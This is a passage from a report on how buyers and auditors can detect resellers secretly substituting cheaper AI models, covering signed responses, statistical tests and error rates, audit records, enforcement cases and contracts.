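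Guan deliberately claims only that the signature proves the developer vouched for this answer to this request. It doesn't prove which weights the developer ran, so the customer still has to trust the developer.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested signatures on New API, one of the packages that many relays use. Their scheme signs only the commands an AI agent carries out, because they were worried about relays altering those commands. It rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and it added 0.0167 percent to response times. It leaves ordinary text unsigned, so a relay could still substitute the model that writes a summary or a translation. The signature would also have to cover the model's name to catch a swap between two models from the same developer.

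No developer appears to have offered signed responses by spring 2026. Luo and colleagues wrote in May that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags to their answers, and Guan presented *AEX* in March as a proposal.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, suggest putting a hidden mark in the short summary of reasoning that some models show with their answers. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words, and a small add-on makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can then check any summary by counting the listed words, without access to the service's records. But the mark identifies only the summary, so a relay could attach a genuine summary to an answer from a cheaper model. The developer would also have to install the add-on.

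### Cost, adoption and remaining trust

| Check | Who has to cooperate | Reported cost | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring past requests | Other customers, if pooled | Minutes of computing per 200 answers | The customers' records |
| Trusted hardware | The host | 3 to 20% of throughput | The chip's manufacturer |
| Token-DiFR | The host, for seeds and sampling code | One extra pass per checked answer | The checker |
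| *TOPLOC* | The host | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | That the host didn't write the text with a cheaper model |
| *IMMACULATE* | The host | About 1% of throughput | That the host can't recognize the audit |
| Signed responses | The developer and the relay | 0.0167% of response time | The developer |

Cost is not the main obstacle to any of these checks. An honest host could share its seeds for almost nothing, and buyers of open-weight models could reasonably prefer hosts that do. Developers of those models also have a reason to push for seed sharing, since a bad host makes their model look bad. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which tool use on some hosts was only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference.

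Developers of proprietary models have mixed incentives to sign responses. When a relay passes off a cheap model as Claude, customers may blame Anthropic for the poor answers. But Anthropic bans the accounts that many relays depend on, and a signature that passed through those relays would make their service easier to trust. Signing is more attractive for authorized channels, where the developer wants the sale to go ahead.

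An unauthorized relay would probably remove the signatures even if it sold the real model, because once a customer published a signed answer, the developer could find and close the account that had received it. A missing signature would therefore be good evidence against an authorized reseller that had promised to pass signatures on, but weak evidence that an unauthorized relay had swapped the model.

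## What a failed test proves and who can act on it

Since developers don't yet sign their models' answers, an accusation of substitution usually rests on a failed statistical test. The failure shows only that the endpoint's answers differed from the reference. An auditor who wants to say that a reseller cheated its customers also has to show that a different model produced the answers, that the reseller's offer was false, and that the reseller knew it.

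### From a difference to an accusation

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The answers differ from the reference | Failure in Model Equality Testing, RUT, API-TAIL or KBF | Compression, a hidden prompt, an outdated reference |
| Another model wrote them | A match with a particular substitute, after tests against honest configurations of the claimed model | A similar model missing from the database |
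| The offer was false | The offer and terms, saved on the day of purchase | A fallback or compressed version that the seller disclosed |
| The seller knew | Routing settings, invoices, internal messages, or no change after a warning | A swap by an upstream supplier |

In *KBF*, the verdict "DIFFERENT" means that an endpoint's answers are inconsistent with the reference. The test examines the whole service, including any hidden prompt, so it can't show that the weights are wrong. *KBF* treats the relays it flagged as cases for further investigation.

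An auditor can strengthen the case for substitution by testing the suspected substitute directly. For example, if LLMmap matches an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-7B, the auditor can run Qwen2.5-7B locally and use it as the reference in a new audit with new prompts. If the endpoint fails the audit against GPT-4o-mini but passes the one against Qwen2.5-7B, and the new audit is large enough to reject other small models, substitution becomes by far the most likely explanation.

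The substitute's developer may have better evidence than any outside tester. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot, of forwarding Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. These are a competitor's allegations, but they rest on records of requests rather than the style of the answers. When a relay sells GLM as Claude, Anthropic has no records because the requests never reach it. GLM's developer would see those requests if the relay used its service.

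Whether the offer was false depends on what the seller told the customer. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from July, described how Anthropic passed some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic notified the user and identified the answering model in the response. An honest relay selling Fable 5 would therefore have delivered some Opus 4.8 answers, and an auditor who used sensitive prompts could have blamed the relay for Anthropic's own fallback.

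Disclosure can also be too obscure to help the customer. GMagazine's *The line in the response object*, a commentary from a little-known site, contrasts Anthropic's notices with OpenRouter's treatment of quantized models. OpenRouter documents their use, but customers have to change the default to avoid them. The commentary argues that US regulators have treated similar arrangements in other consumer markets as "dark patterns", designs that steer customers into choices they wouldn't knowingly make. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in a case about model precision.

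Proving that the seller knew about a swap is hardest when the seller is a relay, because a supplier may have made the swap. Lenhard describes the market as four layers deep. A host that runs the weights itself can't blame a supplier as easily, although it could have loaded the wrong file by mistake. But the FTC can act against a misleading offer without proving that the seller meant to mislead anyone, so an authority may not need to prove that the seller knew.

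### How often a flag is right

In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutes. These error rates alone don't determine the chance that a flagged endpoint is serving a substitute, which also depends on how common substitution is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 endpoints substitute. The test catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 27 of the 900 honest ones, so 95 of its 122 flags, or 78 percent, are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 substitute, it catches 19 and wrongly flags about 29, and only 39 percent of its flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

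*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*a*],

where *b* is the share of endpoints that substitute, *s* is the share of substitutes the test catches and *a* is its false-alarm rate.

No audit has measured *b* for the whole market. It is probably higher among endpoints that have drawn customer complaints than among endpoints picked at random, so a flag is stronger evidence in a complaint investigation than in a general survey. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the trial used only three honest endpoints. With the less favorable rates that *KBF* found for LLMmap, only 21 percent of flags would be correct if one endpoint in ten serves a substitute model.

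A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. In the same trial, Model Equality Testing had a false-alarm rate of 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent of substitutes. The table shows the share of flagged endpoints that really substitute another model. Its last column assumes that one honest endpoint in 100 has a harmless hidden prompt that sets off both tests.

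| Endpoints that substitute | LLMmap alone | Both tests, independent errors | Both tests, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 98% | 89% |
| 1 in 50 | 39% | 92% | 59% |

An auditor should choose a second test that measures something different from the first, such as facts instead of writing style, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. Requiring both tests to fail also lowers the share of substitutes caught to 77 percent.

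An auditor needs more evidence to name a reseller than a researcher needs to avoid one, because a mistaken accusation can ruin the reseller's business, while a researcher who wrongly avoids a reseller loses little. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint that fails any of four checks: LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, stable accuracy and response times over at least three sessions, and a verifiable legal identity. At the error rates above, the two statistical tests alone would reject about 7.5 percent of endpoints that serve the advertised model.

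### Correcting for many endpoints

False alarms accumulate when an auditor tests a whole market. A test with a 3 percent false-alarm rate has a 52 percent chance of flagging at least one of 24 honest endpoints. It would flag 0.7 of them on average, far fewer than the 11 that LLMmap flagged in the shadow API audit.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of endpoints. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, an auditor testing 24 endpoints allows each one a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. In *KBF*'s audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 224 questions, the correction would raise the threshold from 16 mismatches to 21.

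A cheap model that answered every question would still fail easily. But if it answered only one question in ten, the audit would produce about 19 mismatches on average, which is enough to fail the endpoint when the auditor tests it alone but not as one of 24. The auditor can recover the lost statistical power by asking more questions.

A survey that names nobody can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false instead of the chance of any false flag. The auditor ranks the 24 p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no higher than its rank times 0.05/24, and flags that endpoint and all those before it. If ten endpoints are flagged, the tenth can have a p-value as high as 0.021. An auditor who wants to name sellers should use the stricter rule, because a false flag harms an honest seller even when the average error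 rate is low.

### What the record should contain

Someone who distrusts the auditor should be able to repeat the analysis from the file alone. When the General Accounting Office reviewed the FTC's funeral home inspections, missing price lists and unexplained decisions made that impossible. A record of a model audit should include:

- **The offer:** dated copies of the product page, price tier, terms and any notice about fallbacks or precision, along with the endpoint's address and the exact model name.
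- **The purchase:** receipts, account records and the charge for each request, which show that the auditor bought the advertised product.
- **The exchanges:** every request and unedited reply with its time, settings, token counts and response time. Failed requests belong in the file too.
- **The reference runs:** the same details for the trusted copy, including its version and software, and results from a known honest endpoint and a known substitute.
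- **The decision rule:** the threshold, number of requests, cleaning rules and retest plan, with a hash published before the audit began.
- **The full list of tests:** every endpoint and method tried, including those that found nothing. Without it, readers can't correct for the number of attempts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers archive and release raw responses and the details of each request, so that others can reexamine where the responses came from. Raw responses are especially useful when a test turns out to be faulty. For example, no one could have found the missing space that made a Mistral endpoint look suspicious from a file of scores alone.

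A court may also ask how the test works. Rule 901(b)(9) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. To show accuracy, an auditor would need error rates from endpoints like the one in dispute, not just from a laboratory copy of the model.

### Retest first, then ask the seller

Retesting can substantially change how many endpoints appear to fail. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), by the vendor BazaarLink, reports that 10 of 171 endpoints gave at least one sign of substitution during 14 days of testing in April. Only two of 149 met a stricter rule that required repeated signs. The other signs may have been false alarms, brief faults or intermittent substitution.

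A retest should use new prompts, new accounts and fresh reference answers, since reusing the old ones could repeat the first audit's mistakes. It should also run for several weeks, in case the relay substitutes only some of the time. If the endpoint later passes, the auditor should still keep the first failure in the record and describe it as a difference that didn't recur.

There is good reason to ask the seller for a reply before publishing a failed test. The seller may be able to point to a disclosed fallback, a supplier's fault or an error in the test. A relay may also have logs showing which upstream account handled the disputed requests. *KBF* treats the false-alarm rate as its main safety measure because a false accusation is harmful, and a reply can reveal errors that the published rate doesn't cover.

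The warning also gives a dishonest seller time to switch back to the claimed model, delete its logs or shut down. That is a reason to finish testing before contacting the seller, but it doesn't justify withholding the findings from a seller the auditor intends to name.

An auditor could finish the retest, publish a hash of the complete record, and then give the seller perhaps ten working days to respond. The seller needs the test times, some of the prompts and answers, and an explanation of the test. The auditor can keep other prompts secret for later checks and publish the seller's reply with the results. If the endpoint still fails a month after the warning, the seller can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect a problem.

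### Enforcement so far

No public penalty or court judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern a reseller that secretly swapped one model for another. Authorities have acted on related conduct, mainly in China.

In February 2026, China's market regulator publicized a case against Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology, which had sold a "Chinese version of ChatGPT" on WeChat. Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services* gives the fine as 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000. According to National Law Review, the company did supply the real model through OpenAI's API, and its offense was to use a similar logo and description that confused customers about who ran the service. Kangxin's *Riding the Coattails of ChatGPT?* dates the conduct to a two-month period that ended in February 2023.

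On June 8, 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones, but the warning was advice to the public and penalized nobody. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), the 中国新闻周刊 article that reports the warning, also describes a relay operator who said Shanghai police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He also said he couldn't refund his customers' balances, so his detention left them worse off.

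China's internet regulator ran a campaign against AI abuses in 2026 and had acted against more than 2,400 websites, apps and other services by September. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven kinds of example case, including impersonation and false information, but not model substitution.

In the United States, the FTC still pursues deceptive claims about AI products. DLA Piper (2026) cites the FTC's case against the company Growth Cave, which was resolved in January 2026 and did not involve a swapped model. The law against deception seems broad enough to cover substitution, and finding a seller that US authorities can reach may be harder.

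### Who could act

Consumer authorities can do more than private auditors. The EU regulation that allows covert test purchases also lets authorities trace payments and find out who owns a website. These powers matter because most shadow API operators don't reveal who they are. Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. A payment company may know who receives the money even when the customer doesn't, but a European or American authority would often need help from China to get the name.

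Registration could make some sellers easier to find. A relay operator told 中国新闻周刊 that his upstream supplier now accepts only resellers with a Chinese internet service registration, which requires a legally established company. Small anonymous sellers may skip registration and buy from other suppliers.

Model developers enforce their terms by banning accounts, but a ban punishes unauthorized resale rather than substitution. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic found that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and had new accounts ready to replace those it lost. Anthropic also asks some users for photo identification and a live selfie. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that suppliers have responded by recruiting people in lower-income countries to pass the checks in person.

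Bans could even make substitution more common, because they leave relays with less access to the real Claude, and a relay that never supplies Claude has no accounts to lose. A developer that wants to protect customers could instead challenge the seller's use of the model's name. The fine in Shanghai suggests that Chinese law can apply to confusion over a product's source, although a relay that openly presents itself as a reseller would be a different case.

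Routing platforms could act faster than either by suspending a host or sending it less traffic. They know which company runs each endpoint and can compare several hosts that sell the same model. They could also require hosts to share seeds or provide hardware reports as a condition of listing. A host dropped by a large platform could lose much of its business overnight, so the platform should retest and hear the host's explanation before removing it permanently. Platforms have no such power over relays that sell directly to customers.

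### Business customers and buyers who break the rules

Many buyers of model access are companies, and consumer law may not protect them. EU consumer law, for instance, generally covers people buying for purposes outside their trade or profession. A company therefore has to rely more on its contract. The legal experts cited by 商傳媒 add that model access usually counts as a service, so warranty rules written for goods are hard to apply.

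A contract that promises only "access to Claude" leaves room for the buyer and seller to dispute what counts as the same model. A better contract names the exact version, the lowest acceptable precision and any permitted fallback, and requires the seller to keep routing records. It can also specify the test, the number of failures that counts as a breach, and the refund.

Customers of unauthorized relays are in the weakest position. A programmer in China who buys Claude through a relay is using a service that Anthropic doesn't sell there, and Anthropic has little reason to help with a refund. Complaining to an authority could expose the buyer's own breach, and a successful complaint might close the relay while it still holds the buyer's prepaid balance. A consumer group can reduce the risk of exposure by collecting complaints and removing names before passing on the evidence, but a buyer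 who wants money back will usually have to be identified.
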